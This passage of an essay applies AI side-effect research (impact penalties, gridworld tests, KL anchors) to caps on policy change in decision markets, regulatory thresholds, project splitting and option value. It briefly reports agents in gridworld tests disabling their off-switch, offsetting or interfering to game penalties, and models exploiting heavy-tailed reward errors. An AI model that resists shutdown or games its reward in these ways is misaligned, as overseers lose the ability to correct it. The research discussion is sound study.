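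AI researchers met the same problems when they tried to stop programs from causing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. An impact penalty is a term subtracted from an AI system's reward in proportion to how much it changes its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into a baseline and a distance measure *d*:

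total reward = task reward − *β* × *d*(current state, baseline state)

The constant *β* sets how much a given change costs. Krakovna and colleagues preferred a penalty to an outright ban because a robot that may never do anything irreversible can't make an omelette. With a penalty, it breaks the eggs if the reward is large enough but still walks around a vase. The equivalent for a decision market is a margin that grows with the size of the policy:

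adopt if *g* > *β* × *d*

If a third of a policy brings a third of the gain and a third of the change, that third passes if and only if the whole policy does. This is not true under a fixed margin combined with a step cap.

Krakovna and colleagues ran their tests in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one of them, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner, and the program only has to walk to its goal. When the baseline was the starting state, penalties that distinguished large changes from small ones led the program to take the sushi off the belt, because the diner eating it would have permanently changed the world. They call this interference, and it corresponds to the country having to stop the bus closures.

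In another test, the belt carried a vase towards its destruction and the program earned a reward for rescuing it. When the baseline was a forecast, made at the start, of what would happen if the program did nothing, most of the penalties led the program to lift the vase off the belt, collect the reward and put it back. This is called offsetting, and closing the rescued bus routes is the same behavior. Penalties whose baseline was a new forecast at every step, known as "stepwise inaction", avoided both failures.

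Stepwise inaction needs a correction for delayed effects. If the program puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the new baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the entire future after the action with the entire future after doing nothing. A step cap would need the same correction for any law whose effects take years to appear.

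### What counts as distance

The simplest distance measure is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, counts how much access to other states the program has lost:

distance = average over all states *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0)

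*R*(*x*, *y*) measures how easily the program can get from *x* to *y*. It equals 1 if the program is already there, shrinks slightly with each step needed and is 0 if *y* is out of reach. In a third gridworld, the program could reach its goal fastest by pushing a box into a corner, where the box would stay stuck. The simple measure gave the maximum penalty for moving the box in any direction, so the program took the short route. Relative reachability penalized pushing the box into the corner more heavily, so the program pushed it to the side instead.

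Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. Their method gives the program a set of extra goals and penalizes any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty = sum over goals *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(action) − *Q*ᵢ(doing nothing)|

adjusted reward = task reward − *λ* × penalty / scale

*Q*ᵢ is how well the program could do at goal *i* after the action, the scale is the sum of the *Q*ᵢ after doing nothing, and *λ* plays the part of *β*. The extra goals can be random. Turner and colleagues reason that an action that ruins the program's chances at many arbitrary goals probably ruins its chances at the right one too. They compared several versions in five gridworlds:

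| Design | Keeps a crate out of the corner | Avoids a person | Leaves its off-switch alone | Keeps a rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, original forecast | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
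| Attainable utility, stepwise, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, gains and losses | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The version of relative reachability in this table used the original forecast as its baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains too. The choice between states and goals therefore seems to matter less than the choice of baseline and whether gains are counted.

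The off-switch test suggests a reason to count gains as well as losses. A program that disables its off-switch keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, so a measure that counts only losses doesn't penalize it. Similarly, a law that let a government postpone elections might not worsen any statistic, though it would greatly increase what that government could do. But Krakovna and colleagues note that counting gains also penalizes improvements.

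In Turner and colleagues' tests, as few as five random goals were enough. That would be more surprising in a country than in a gridworld, where nearly every goal depends on the same few objects and on being free to move. In the same tests, when *λ* exceeded 1, the program never went to its goal because the penalty for finishing was larger than the reward.

### From gridworlds to language models

Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical outside very small worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that existing impact measures don't suit advanced AI agents, because those agents work in settings that nobody can fully observe. Measuring the impact of a national policy raises the same problem, since nobody can fully observe a country either.

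Some later work keeps the basic design. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) also uses the stepwise baseline, but penalizes only harmful effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight *λ* as the system runs, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. A country could likewise raise *β* after a run of harmful policies, but only if somebody noticed the harm, a condition that is hard to meet when the cap is there to protect values that nobody measures.

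*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) says that researchers have mostly tested language-model agents for side effects after training. *HarvestBench* (2026), for example, tests whether an agent will spend fuel to avoid killing animals that its instructions never mention.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty. Its agents could grant each other favors, some of which were traps that could harm an absent team. The penalty cut the rate of harm among these trap favors from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favors granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. This is a reasonable trade, but the penalty applied to a harm the researchers had already identified. The result provides little evidence about unidentified harms, where a general measure of size would be most useful.

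### When doing nothing means a crash

The stepwise baseline can also fail. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a program driving a car on a winding road. If "doing nothing" means that the program stops steering, then doing nothing at any step leads to a crash. The program therefore receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

Government budgets have the same problem. When US funding lapsed for 43 days from October 1, 2025, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published about a fifth of its usual volume (Leahey 2026, *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed*). If inaction means passing no budget, renewing last year's budget unchanged counts as a very large change. A budget that nearly stopped agencies from publishing rules would seem a much smaller change, because a shutdown would do the same.

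A better default for the car is to keep following the road, and a better default for the budget might be to continue existing programs. But somebody has to decide what counts as continuing a program when prices rise or its legal authority expires, and that decision could determine which policies pass.

The baseline used to measure the size of a policy change shouldn't also be used as a standard of success. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that research on side effects uses a baseline to measure impact, whereas other work uses one to judge how well a system performs. If a pension fund is about to collapse, the collapse is a sensible baseline for measuring the size of a rescue, but staying close to it has no merit. A strict cap on distance from that baseline would block the rescue because preventing the collapse is such a large change.

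### How the description changes the distance

Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, so the measured distance depends on how finely the designers divide up the world. Suppose they describe a country only by whether a wetland is intact or drained and whether a railway is open or closed, giving four possible states. Permanently draining the wetland puts two of the four out of reach, so its distance is 0.5, the same as for permanently closing the railway.

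Now suppose the statisticians replace "intact" with three grades of wetland health. Draining the wetland then rules out six of the eight states, so its distance rises to 0.75 while the railway's stays at 0.5, even though neither policy has changed. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people value them, perhaps using human feedback. That would help, but the weights could leave out the same things as the welfare measure.

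### Two policies on four measures

A country can't list all its possible states, so a practical cap would use something simpler, such as money spent, people affected, legal duties altered or shifts in forecasts. The last of these comes closest to attainable utility. For each of *n* indicators, the exchange would run a pass market and a fail market, and the country would compute:

size = (1/*n*) × sum over indicators of |pass forecast − fail forecast| / usual yearly variation

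Suppose one proposal raises the state pension and another limits how much river water farms may take. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Pension rise | Water limits | Larger policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money spent each year | $6 billion | $40 million | Pension rise |
| People directly affected | 12 million | 90,000 | Pension rise |
| Legal duties added, removed or changed | 1 | 260 | Water limits |
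| Average shift in six forecasts | 0.40 | 0.50 | Water limits |

The pension rise shifts the forecast for poverty among the old by 1.5 times its usual yearly variation, public debt by 0.6 times and household spending by 0.3 times. On the same scale, the water limits shift river levels by 1.5, farm income by 0.9 and food prices by 0.6. If the country doesn't track river levels, the averages become 0.48 for the pension rise and 0.30 for the water limits, which reverses the ranking and makes the pension rise the larger change.

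The number of people affected depends just as heavily on how "affected" is defined. If paying slightly more for food qualifies, the water limits affect the whole population. A head count also counts someone who loses a dollar the same as someone who loses a home, much as the simplest gridworld measure scored one broken vase the same as a hundred.

Forecast shifts are probably the best measure for a step cap, because the list can include things that the welfare measure leaves out. But they reflect what traders expect to happen, not what remains possible, so selling the roads forever might barely change the score if traders expect traffic to continue as before. Noise also inflates the score, because the formula counts errors in either direction as change. If noise in each shift has a standard deviation of 0.5, a policy that affects nothing will score 0.40 on average, the same as the pension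 rise would with noise-free prices. The country would have to ignore shifts within the noise or pay for busier markets.

Legal duties are easier to count. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) counted words such as "shall" and "must" in US federal regulations and found that the total rose from about 400,000 in 1970 to 1.1 million in 2024. Leahey uses software that extracts each duty and who must perform it. The software found 1,365 duties in the 234 final rules of October 2026. One of those rules, on a security zone in Los Angeles Harbor, contained a single duty.

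Such counts are a poor measure of importance, and McLaughlin and Mulligan report that experts haven't settled on one way to quantify regulation. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025* reports 129 deregulatory actions for each significant new regulation if changes to guidance and policies count, but 43 if only changes to the Code of Federal Regulations do. American Action Forum's *2025 The Year in Regulation* attributes much of the nearly $130 billion in net savings for calendar year 2025 to two rulemakings. Nou and Stiglitz found that agencies have increasingly bundled several subjects into one rule, which makes counting whole rules even less reliable.

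### The $100 million threshold

Governments mostly use size tests to decide how much scrutiny a policy gets, rather than to limit its size. In the United States, agencies have had to prepare a detailed cost-benefit analysis since 1981 for rules with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's executive office, reviews these rules. President Clinton kept the $100 million figure in 1993 but also let OIRA review smaller rules for other reasons, such as a novel legal issue.

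A fixed dollar threshold becomes stricter as prices rise. Mendelson and Wiener (2014), in *Responding to Agency Avoidance*, note that $100 million in 2013 was worth $39 million in 1981 dollars. Legal Planet's *Bracket Creep at OIRA* (2022) argues for a threshold of at least $300 million, or arguably $700 million after adjusting for economic growth as well as inflation.

In April 2023, an order by President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million and required an adjustment for GDP growth every three years, as Government Executive (2023) reported. OIRA's head said this would focus its resources where they did the most good. According to Ballotpedia's *Significant rule*, President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the first adjustment, which restored the $100 million threshold. A month later, he brought most independent agencies into the review system. OIRA's *Executive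 Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) still listed the $100 million threshold in July 2026, along with an alternative test of material harm to, for example, jobs, health or the environment.

These changes make it hard to compare rules across years. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Economically significant rules* lists 243 rules under Trump at the lower threshold and 222 in Biden's final year at the higher one, so the totals don't show which government planned more large rules.

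The UK judges the size of a measure only by its direct cost to business. Under *Measures that require scrutiny by the Regulatory Policy Committee*, a measure is exempt from full independent scrutiny if its estimated net cost to business is below £10 million a year. Read literally, this step treats a measure that saves businesses £1 billion as small. The gridworld penalties that counted only losses had a similar gap. An earlier version of the UK system also exempted temporary measures. Stephen Gibson, who chaired the Regulatory Policy Committee, explained in the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Revision of the Better Regulation Framework* (2024) that this had exempted the Covid rules on whether shops and gyms could open.

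### Evidence of rules kept below the threshold

A threshold gives people a reason to stay just under it. *OIRA Avoidance* (2011), an unsigned article in the Harvard Law Review, examined three US agencies' rules from 2000 to 2010 that OIRA eventually reviewed as economically significant. It compared the agencies' initial classifications of those rules with OIRA's later decisions.

| Agency | Rules | First classed too low or left undecided |
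|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | 78 | 16 |
| Department of the Interior | 22 | 4 |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 10 | 3 |

The Interior Department's four rules covered contentious subjects such as oil royalties and abandoned mines, while its routine rules on hunting birds never changed class. This pattern could reflect either a deliberate strategy or honest uncertainty about unfamiliar policies. Two former heads of OIRA, Donald Arbuckle and Sally Katzen, disagreed about the motive. Arbuckle described agencies that chose low estimates or split rules, while Katzen attributed most cases to mistakes. Katzen also recalled that when OIRA checked in 1993, few rules were close to $100 million.

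Mendelson and Wiener object that the first classifications came from a preliminary agenda, which agencies often published before they worked out a rule's details. They also cite a study of 25 agencies by Alex Acs and Charles Cameron, who found no sign that agencies split large rules to avoid review. But Acs and Cameron found that agencies produced more rules below the threshold when OIRA reviewed them more often, though they called their data a "coarse metric". The classification figures could also be too low, because they include only the rules that OIRA caught.

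The British evidence is also inconclusive. Gibson told the committee that very few assessments had fallen between £5 million and £10 million. But the threshold had been £5 million until the change, so a department avoiding scrutiny would have kept its estimate below £5 million.

Agencies can also make the size of a rule hard to estimate. *OIRA Avoidance* describes a 1988 rule on separating abortion services from federally funded family planning. The health department replaced a fixed requirement with a case-by-case test, then argued that the costs were too speculative to require review. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the US government, accuses agencies of claiming that rules have no significant effect on small firms while ignoring paperwork hours that they acknowledge elsewhere in the same rule.

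The clearest evidence comes from companies, whose size is easier to measure. Strict US accounting requirements introduced in 2002 apply only to firms with at least $75 million of shares held by outsiders. Dharmapala (2022) found a statistically significant cluster of firms just below $75 million after the law, but not before it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021) estimates that crossing that line costs a firm on the margin about $122,000 a year, so even a modest burden can change behavior.

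A margin that rises with size would weaken this incentive. If the required gain grew by 0.1 points for every $10 million of annual cost, cutting a policy's estimated cost from $101 million to $99 million would lower the required gain by only 0.02 points. Proposers would still benefit from large underestimates, so the estimate should come from someone else, such as traders in a separate market on the policy's cost.

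## How many small approved changes add up

A cap on the size of each policy doesn't limit how far a series of policies can take a country. Suppose a country caps every policy at one unit of change and adopts 50 policies of that size. If their directions are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the country typically ends up about 7 units from where it started, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of policies. If they all point the same way, the country ends up 50 units away.

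Most sequences fall somewhere in between. Let *μ* be the average distance that each step covers in a shared direction:

typical distance after *n* steps = √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*μ*²)

With a *μ* of 0.2, the country is about 12 units from where it started after 50 steps and 102 after 500. With no shared direction, 500 steps would take it only 22 units. If the sequence is long enough, even a weak shared direction affects the distance more than everything else does.

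The policies a decision market adopts move the country in a shared direction because each must be predicted to raise the same measure. Suppose one unit of change can raise measured welfare by at most 1 point, and the margin is 0.4 points. If the predicted gains come true, 50 adopted policies raise measured welfare by at least 20 points, so the country must have moved at least 20 units. With a higher margin, fewer policies pass, but those that do are more closely aligned.

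The fail market doesn't correct for this, because its price already includes the effects of earlier policies.

### Losses too small to notice

Suppose each policy raises measured welfare by 0.4 points but also uses up some quiet countryside, which the measure omits. The first policy destroys countryside worth 0.02 points, the second 0.04 and so on, because the remaining countryside becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. People don't notice a loss of 1 point or less.

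| Policies adopted | Measured gain | Unmeasured loss | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 12.0 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| 39 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 20.0 | 25.5 | −5.5 |

Every policy after the 20th does harm, but the market still correctly predicts a measured gain of 0.4 points each time. Even the 50th policy reduces the countryside by only 1 point, so nobody notices the loss from any single policy.

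In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce described preferences with this kind of blind spot, using a structure he called a semiorder. A person prefers *x* to *y* only if the difference in value is large enough to notice:

*x* is clearly better than *y* if *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) + *δ*

Here *u* is the value of each option and *δ* is the smallest noticeable difference. Luce imagined 401 cups of coffee, each with slightly more sugar than the last. A drinker can't taste the difference between neighboring cups but strongly prefers the first to the last. Similarly, if *δ* is 1 point and each policy lowers *u* by 0.3, no state is clearly worse than the one before it, but the state after four policies is clearly worse than the original.

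A margin is a *δ* that the country chooses for itself. If the country adopts only policies that the market prices as clear gains, measured welfare can't fall through a series of unnoticeable losses, provided the prices are right. But Hanson's delayed veto blocks a policy only if it clearly lowers welfare under next year's definition. If "clearly" means by at least 0.2 points, 50 policies that each lower welfare by 0.1 points under that definition could all avoid the veto and together lower it by 5 points before the new definition takes effect.

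MetaDAO's reported threshold of minus 3% for team proposals could let even the measured value decline gradually. Ten consecutive proposals, each with a predicted loss of 2.9%, would all pass and together reduce the token's value by about a quarter.

### Splitting large projects in Europe

A cap also gives proposers a reason to split a large policy into pieces that each fit under it. Environmental law has dealt with this problem for decades, because large projects usually need an assessment of their effects and small ones often don't.

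A 1985 European directive let member states set size thresholds for some kinds of project. Ireland required an environmental assessment for new forests above 70 hectares, land reclamation above 100 and peat extraction above 50. In Commission v Ireland, the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999) held that Ireland had exceeded its discretion, partly because its rules left developers able to avoid the thresholds by splitting projects.

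The forestry rule did offer some protection against splitting, by adding up adjacent land that the same applicant had planted within three years. But several developers could each plant just under 70 hectares on neighboring plots, and none would need an assessment. The gap would be larger in a decision market that let the same person make proposals under different names.

In the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare, a survey found 59 new reclamation sites covering 256 hectares, an average of about 4 hectares each. The work destroyed limestone pavement and archaeological remains without any assessment. Ireland replied that the total was insignificant beside the Burren's 30,000 hectares, but the Court concluded that the sites, taken together, were likely to have significant effects. At Clonfinane Bog, peat extraction began in 1994 on an area below the threshold for an assessment. The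 extraction covered more than 50 hectares by 1996, when someone asked whether it needed one.

The European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland because Irish rules allowed projects to be split, and it didn't require proof that anyone had split one on purpose. This avoids the question of motive, which is hard to settle when US agencies may be deliberately keeping rules below a threshold. The European Commission also blamed sheep farming for serious damage on 60,000 hectares, but the Court rejected that complaint because the Commission hadn't shown that grazing counted as a "project". A rule that adds up projects can therefore miss a much larger change that isn't classed as a project.

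The Court has repeated its rule against splitting in many later cases, according to *Environmental impact assessment of projects* (2022), a collection of its rulings. When approval comes in stages, the assessment should accompany the main decision if the effects are identifiable by then. For example, the Court held that a ten-year extension for two Belgian nuclear power stations in principle needed an assessment before parliament adopted it, even though further permits were still to come. A decision market could do the same by pricing the whole road charge before it approves the first third.

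A proposed EU regulation might weaken this protection for extensions. According to the European Parliament's *Speeding-up environmental assessments (Omnibus VIII on environmental legislation)*, authorities would screen each extension but require a full assessment only for major works with risks at least as great as the original project's. *Better, faster, stronger* (2026), by the environmental campaign group ECOS, calls this a loophole for phased expansion. If authorities judged each extension separately, five extensions that each added half the original risk would bring the total to 3.5 times the original without any of them needing a full assessment.

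### The American retreat from cumulative review

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. Its regulations used to explicitly prohibit agencies from making an action's effects count as insignificant by dividing the action into small parts or calling it temporary (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015). For most of the period since 1978, the regulations also required agencies to consider cumulative effects, including those of other people's projects.

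In February 2025, the White House Council on Environmental Quality removed all its regulations implementing the National Environmental Policy Act. It argued that it probably had no power to bind other agencies once President Trump had revoked a 1977 order. Its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final. The Interior Department then dropped its own requirement to analyze cumulative effects, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) reports. Courts can still apply the old requirements to decisions made under them, according to Mondaq's *One Year After Seven County*.

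The Supreme Court also narrowed these reviews in May 2025, in a case about a railway from Utah's oil fields. It ruled 8–0 that the railway's regulator didn't have to study the effects of separate drilling and refining projects (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, note that the ruling also covers projects outside an agency's control.

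Lower courts have since accepted narrower reviews. *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a regulator reviewed a pipeline expansion and left out compressor replacements it had approved earlier. The court agreed that the replacements were a separate project.

Paterson's *After Cumulative Effects* (2026) objects that agencies can now divide a chain of effects by who regulates each part, much as developers once divided projects physically. The case for narrower reviews is that they are faster and that a railway regulator can do little with information about oil wells it doesn't control.

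The argument about control is weaker for a national decision market, which could decide on the railway, the wells and the refineries. But it would still need a way to select which policies to price together, since 20 proposals have more than a million possible combinations. In a reply under Gelman's post, Hanson suggests adopting the first proposal to reach the threshold, then letting traders consider related proposals or cancel the first. He also mentions markets designed to price combinations. Either method could detect policies that conflict on measured welfare, but not the loss of countryside.

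### When the market can relax its own rules

Hanson's nested rules would let the market loosen its own restrictions. The basic rule would be very strict, perhaps treating a price gap as clear only if it lasts a year. Traders could use that rule to approve a looser one beneath it that requires only a week. If a week turned out to be too short, a new proposal under the basic rule could change it to two weeks. Similarly, traders could replace a basic proposal fee of $10 million with a fee of $10,000.

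With this arrangement, the country doesn't have to know the right settings in advance. Traders have money at stake in working out which settings would raise welfare, and the looser rule has to pass the strict test first. Hanson thinks that if some settings are clearly best, countries with different basic rules might end up with nearly the same working rules.

This is a good way to set precautions against noisy prices. If a one-week test would let through policies that lower measured welfare, traders have a reason to bet against adopting the test. But they have no such reason to bet in favor of keeping a precaution that protects unmeasured values.

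Suppose the basic rule stops after 20 of the countryside policies, and a proposed looser rule would allow 50. The looser rule raises the measured gain from 8 points to 20, so it would pass almost any margin. But the true result would fall from a gain of 3.8 points to a loss of 5.5. The delayed veto offers limited protection, because a looser rule could also change the length of the delay.

Rules might also loosen faster than they can be canceled. The first relaxation takes a year, but an even looser rule might then pass in a week under the new one-week rule. Canceling the one-week rule from the basic level would take another year.

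Hanson already does not let the market change constitutional guarantees or the welfare measure. A country could protect its limits on total change in the same way, so that only parliament or voters could relax them. Parliament or voters might be slow to correct a limit that was too strict, but they could consider what the welfare measure leaves out.

### Fixed and moving reference points

AI developers use limits similar to a cap on each step and a cap on total change. Some training methods limit how far each update can move a model from its latest version. Others penalize moving away from a fixed reference model, usually a copy saved before that stage of training. Many developers use both.

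Suppose a model's output is a number drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and training can shift only the average. Shifting it by *x* produces a KL divergence of *x*²/2, so an update that shifts the average by 0.1 produces a divergence of 0.005. After 50 such updates in the same direction, the divergence from the original model is 12.5, which is 2,500 times the divergence from a single update.

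A penalty for leaving the original model can stop this. If the reward rises by 1 for each unit of movement, and the penalty is half the KL divergence, the model's total score is:

score = *x* − 0.5 × *x*²/2

The score peaks when *x* is 2, which the model reaches after 20 updates, and falls if the model moves further. If developers then make the current model the new reference, training can move it another 2 units. After five rounds, it will be 10 units from the original.

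Even a fixed reference helps only if harm tends to increase with distance from it. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors in the reward have heavy tails, a model can get an enormous reward from those errors while staying very close to its reference.

A country could limit drift by setting a maximum distance from a fixed anchor, such as its condition in a chosen year. It could also set a budget for the total size of all changes, limit the number of changes per year, or review the whole path at regular intervals. The table shows each remedy applied to policies of size 1.

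| Remedy | Change in one direction | Unrelated changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within 20 units of a fixed anchor | Stops after 20 policies | Rarely stops within 50 policies | The anchor goes out of date |
| Total budget of 20 units | Stops after 20 policies | Also stops after 20, typically 4.5 units away | Undoing a policy uses up the budget |
| At most 10 policies a year | Reaches 50 units in five years | Reaches about 7 units in five years | The total has no limit |
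| Review after every 10 policies | Depends on the reviewers | Depends on the reviewers | Reviewers may miss the harm |

A total budget works against splitting only if the small pieces count toward it. If the country measures a policy's size by the shift in market forecasts and ignores shifts within the price noise, a proposer could split a policy until every piece counts as zero. Measuring the total distance from a fixed anchor avoids this. But as with the bus routes, a country can move away from its anchor without adopting any new policy, and a strict limit on that distance could then block useful policies.

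The anchor is probably more useful as a trigger for review than as an absolute limit. In the countryside example, a review after ten policies would find a loss of 1.1 points, just large enough to notice. If parliament then added countryside to the measure at its true value, a market with no margin would stop after the 19th policy, with a true gain of 3.8 points. But the reviewers could find that loss only if somebody had recorded the state of the countryside at the start, when it wasn't part of the welfare measure.

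## The value of keeping a decision reversible

A review can lead to repeal only if the country can still undo the policy. Quasi-option value is the value of the information gained by delaying a decision that cannot be undone. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) introduced the idea for cases such as building on wild land, whose future value is uncertain. Quasi-option value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even a country that cares only about average results should sometimes turn down an irreversible policy with a positive expected gain.

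### A policy of unknown quality

Suppose a policy raises welfare by 10 points in each of two periods if it is good and lowers it by 10 points in each period if it is bad. The policy has a 60% chance of being good. After the first period, everyone learns which it is, whether or not the country adopted it.

If the country adopts the policy at once and can never repeal it, it gains an average of 2 points per period, or 4 in total. If it waits, it gains nothing in the first period, then adopts the policy only if it is good, which is worth an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. If it adopts at once and can repeal for free, it gains an average of 2 points in the first period and 6 in the second, or 8 in total.

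A country that waited but learned nothing would adopt in the second period anyway, for an average gain of 2. Learning therefore adds 4 points to the value of waiting, and this increase is the quasi-option value.

| Chance the policy is good | Adopt permanently | Wait, then decide | Adopt with free repeal | Wait without learning | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
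| 60% | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 70% | 8 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| 80% | 12 | 8 | 14 | 6 | 2 |

### The extra margin for an irreversible policy

Let *b* be the expected gain in the first period and *G* the gain in the second, which nobody knows yet. Permanent adoption is worth *b* + E[*G*], and waiting is worth E[max(*G*, 0)], because the country will adopt later only if *G* is positive. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule:

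adopt permanently if *b* > E[max(−*G*, 0)]

The right-hand side is the expected loss that the country would avoid by waiting. Here it is 40% of 10 points, or 4, and the first-period gain is 2, so the country should wait. With these payoffs, a permanent policy needs a 67% chance of being good, while a policy with free repeal needs only 50%.

If repealing the policy would lose the country *c* points, adopting it at once is worth 8 − 0.4*c*, as long as *c* is no more than 10. (Above that, the country would rather keep a bad policy than repeal it.) Adopting at once beats waiting if *c* is less than 5. So the premium should depend on how much would be lost by undoing a policy and how likely the country is to want to undo it.

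The quasi-option value alone is too low a hurdle for the policy's total expected gain. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that the total gain has to exceed the quasi-option value plus a "simple option value", which is the value of being able to adopt later even without learning anything. In this example the quasi-option value is 4 points and the simple option value is 2, so the total gain of 4 falls short of the hurdle of 6. Investment analysts use another option value, from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, which measures how much the chance to wait adds to the best now-or-never choice. Here it is 2.

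Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, estimated the premium for a partly hypothetical case, a mountain tract in Mexico where a wild relative of corn grows. The plant grows back every year and resists several major viruses, so breeders might use it to make corn cheaper. They assumed a 25% chance of any such benefit. The expected future benefit was $0.763 billion from preserving the land and $3.111 billion from developing it. The quasi-option value was still $0.328 billion, so development was worth starting only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

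### When only adoption teaches anything

Waiting is worthwhile only if information arrives in time. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to learn as a necessary condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If the chance of learning the policy's quality before the second period is *r*, waiting is worth 2 + 4*r*, so permanent adoption is better when *r* is below one half.

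The example also assumes that the country learns as much by waiting as by adopting the policy. If only adoption reveals the policy's quality, waiting is worth 2 points instead of 6, which is less than permanent adoption is worth. Adoption with free repeal is still worth 8. If the chance of success is 40%, this kind of trial loses an average of 2 points in the first period, but it is worth 2 points overall because the country keeps the policy only if it works. The trial is worth running at any chance of success above one third, even though the expected first-period loss can be as high as 3.3 points. A rule requiring a positive margin on first-period welfare would block many of these trials.

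Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accept that this reverses the argument for waiting, but they doubt it happens often in conservation. Drilling is probably the only way to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but research can establish whether a wild plant has medical uses without anyone building on its habitat. They also point out that a little development may be enough to learn from. Suppose the country adopts the policy permanently in a tenth of its regions, and this reveals the policy's quality everywhere. It gains 0.2 points in the first period and 6 in the second, less 0.4 for the chance of being stuck with a bad policy in that tenth. The total is 5.8, compared with 4 for permanent adoption everywhere.

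Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024) found in *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature* that expanding step by step can be the best plan when investing more lets the investor learn faster. This supports a step cap more directly than Lindblom's argument does, but only for policies that can't be undone and that people can learn from by adopting them partially. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies deciding whether to install AI systems, adds that a pilot is worth paying for only if it changes what the company can do when it later decides.

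### Choosing how much to commit

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that for a single yes-or-no decision that can't be undone, the prospect of better information never makes adoption more attractive relative to waiting. But when the decision is how much to commit, that prospect can make a larger irreversible commitment more attractive.

His condition concerns how the future value of preserving one more unit now varies with the country's later beliefs. If that value is a convex function of those beliefs, better information is a reason to preserve at least as much as before. If it is concave, better information is a reason to preserve no more than before, and if it is neither, better information can justify preserving either more or less. A planner who is paving farmland for highways meets the convex condition, and should pave less when expecting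 better information.

The prospect of better information usually favors keeping options open, but it may not when a person is deciding how much to save. Saving is the more flexible choice, because money already spent can't be saved later. Yet in Epstein's model, the prospect of better information about investment returns leads people to save more only if their relative risk aversion is below 1. Those with risk aversion above 1 save less, because they expect to invest more wisely and so worry less about the future. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the usual result holds more widely than economists had recognized, but also finds that it can fail when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

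A premium on irreversibility is therefore better justified for the permanent sale of the roads than for the choice between a half-rate and a full-rate charge. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, likewise found that some conclusions must be revised when development can be set at any level between none and full.

### When doing nothing is irreversible

Suppose a developer will drain a wetland this year unless parliament bans it. In each period, the ban gains 10 points if the wetland turns out to matter, which has a 40% chance, and loses 10 points if it doesn't. A permanent ban would lose an average of 4 points over two periods. But if parliament learns the answer after the first period and can then lift the ban, the ban loses an average of 2 points in the first period and gains an average of 4 in the second. The ban is worth adopting because rejecting it can't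 be undone. A margin that always protects the status quo would wrongly favor rejecting it.

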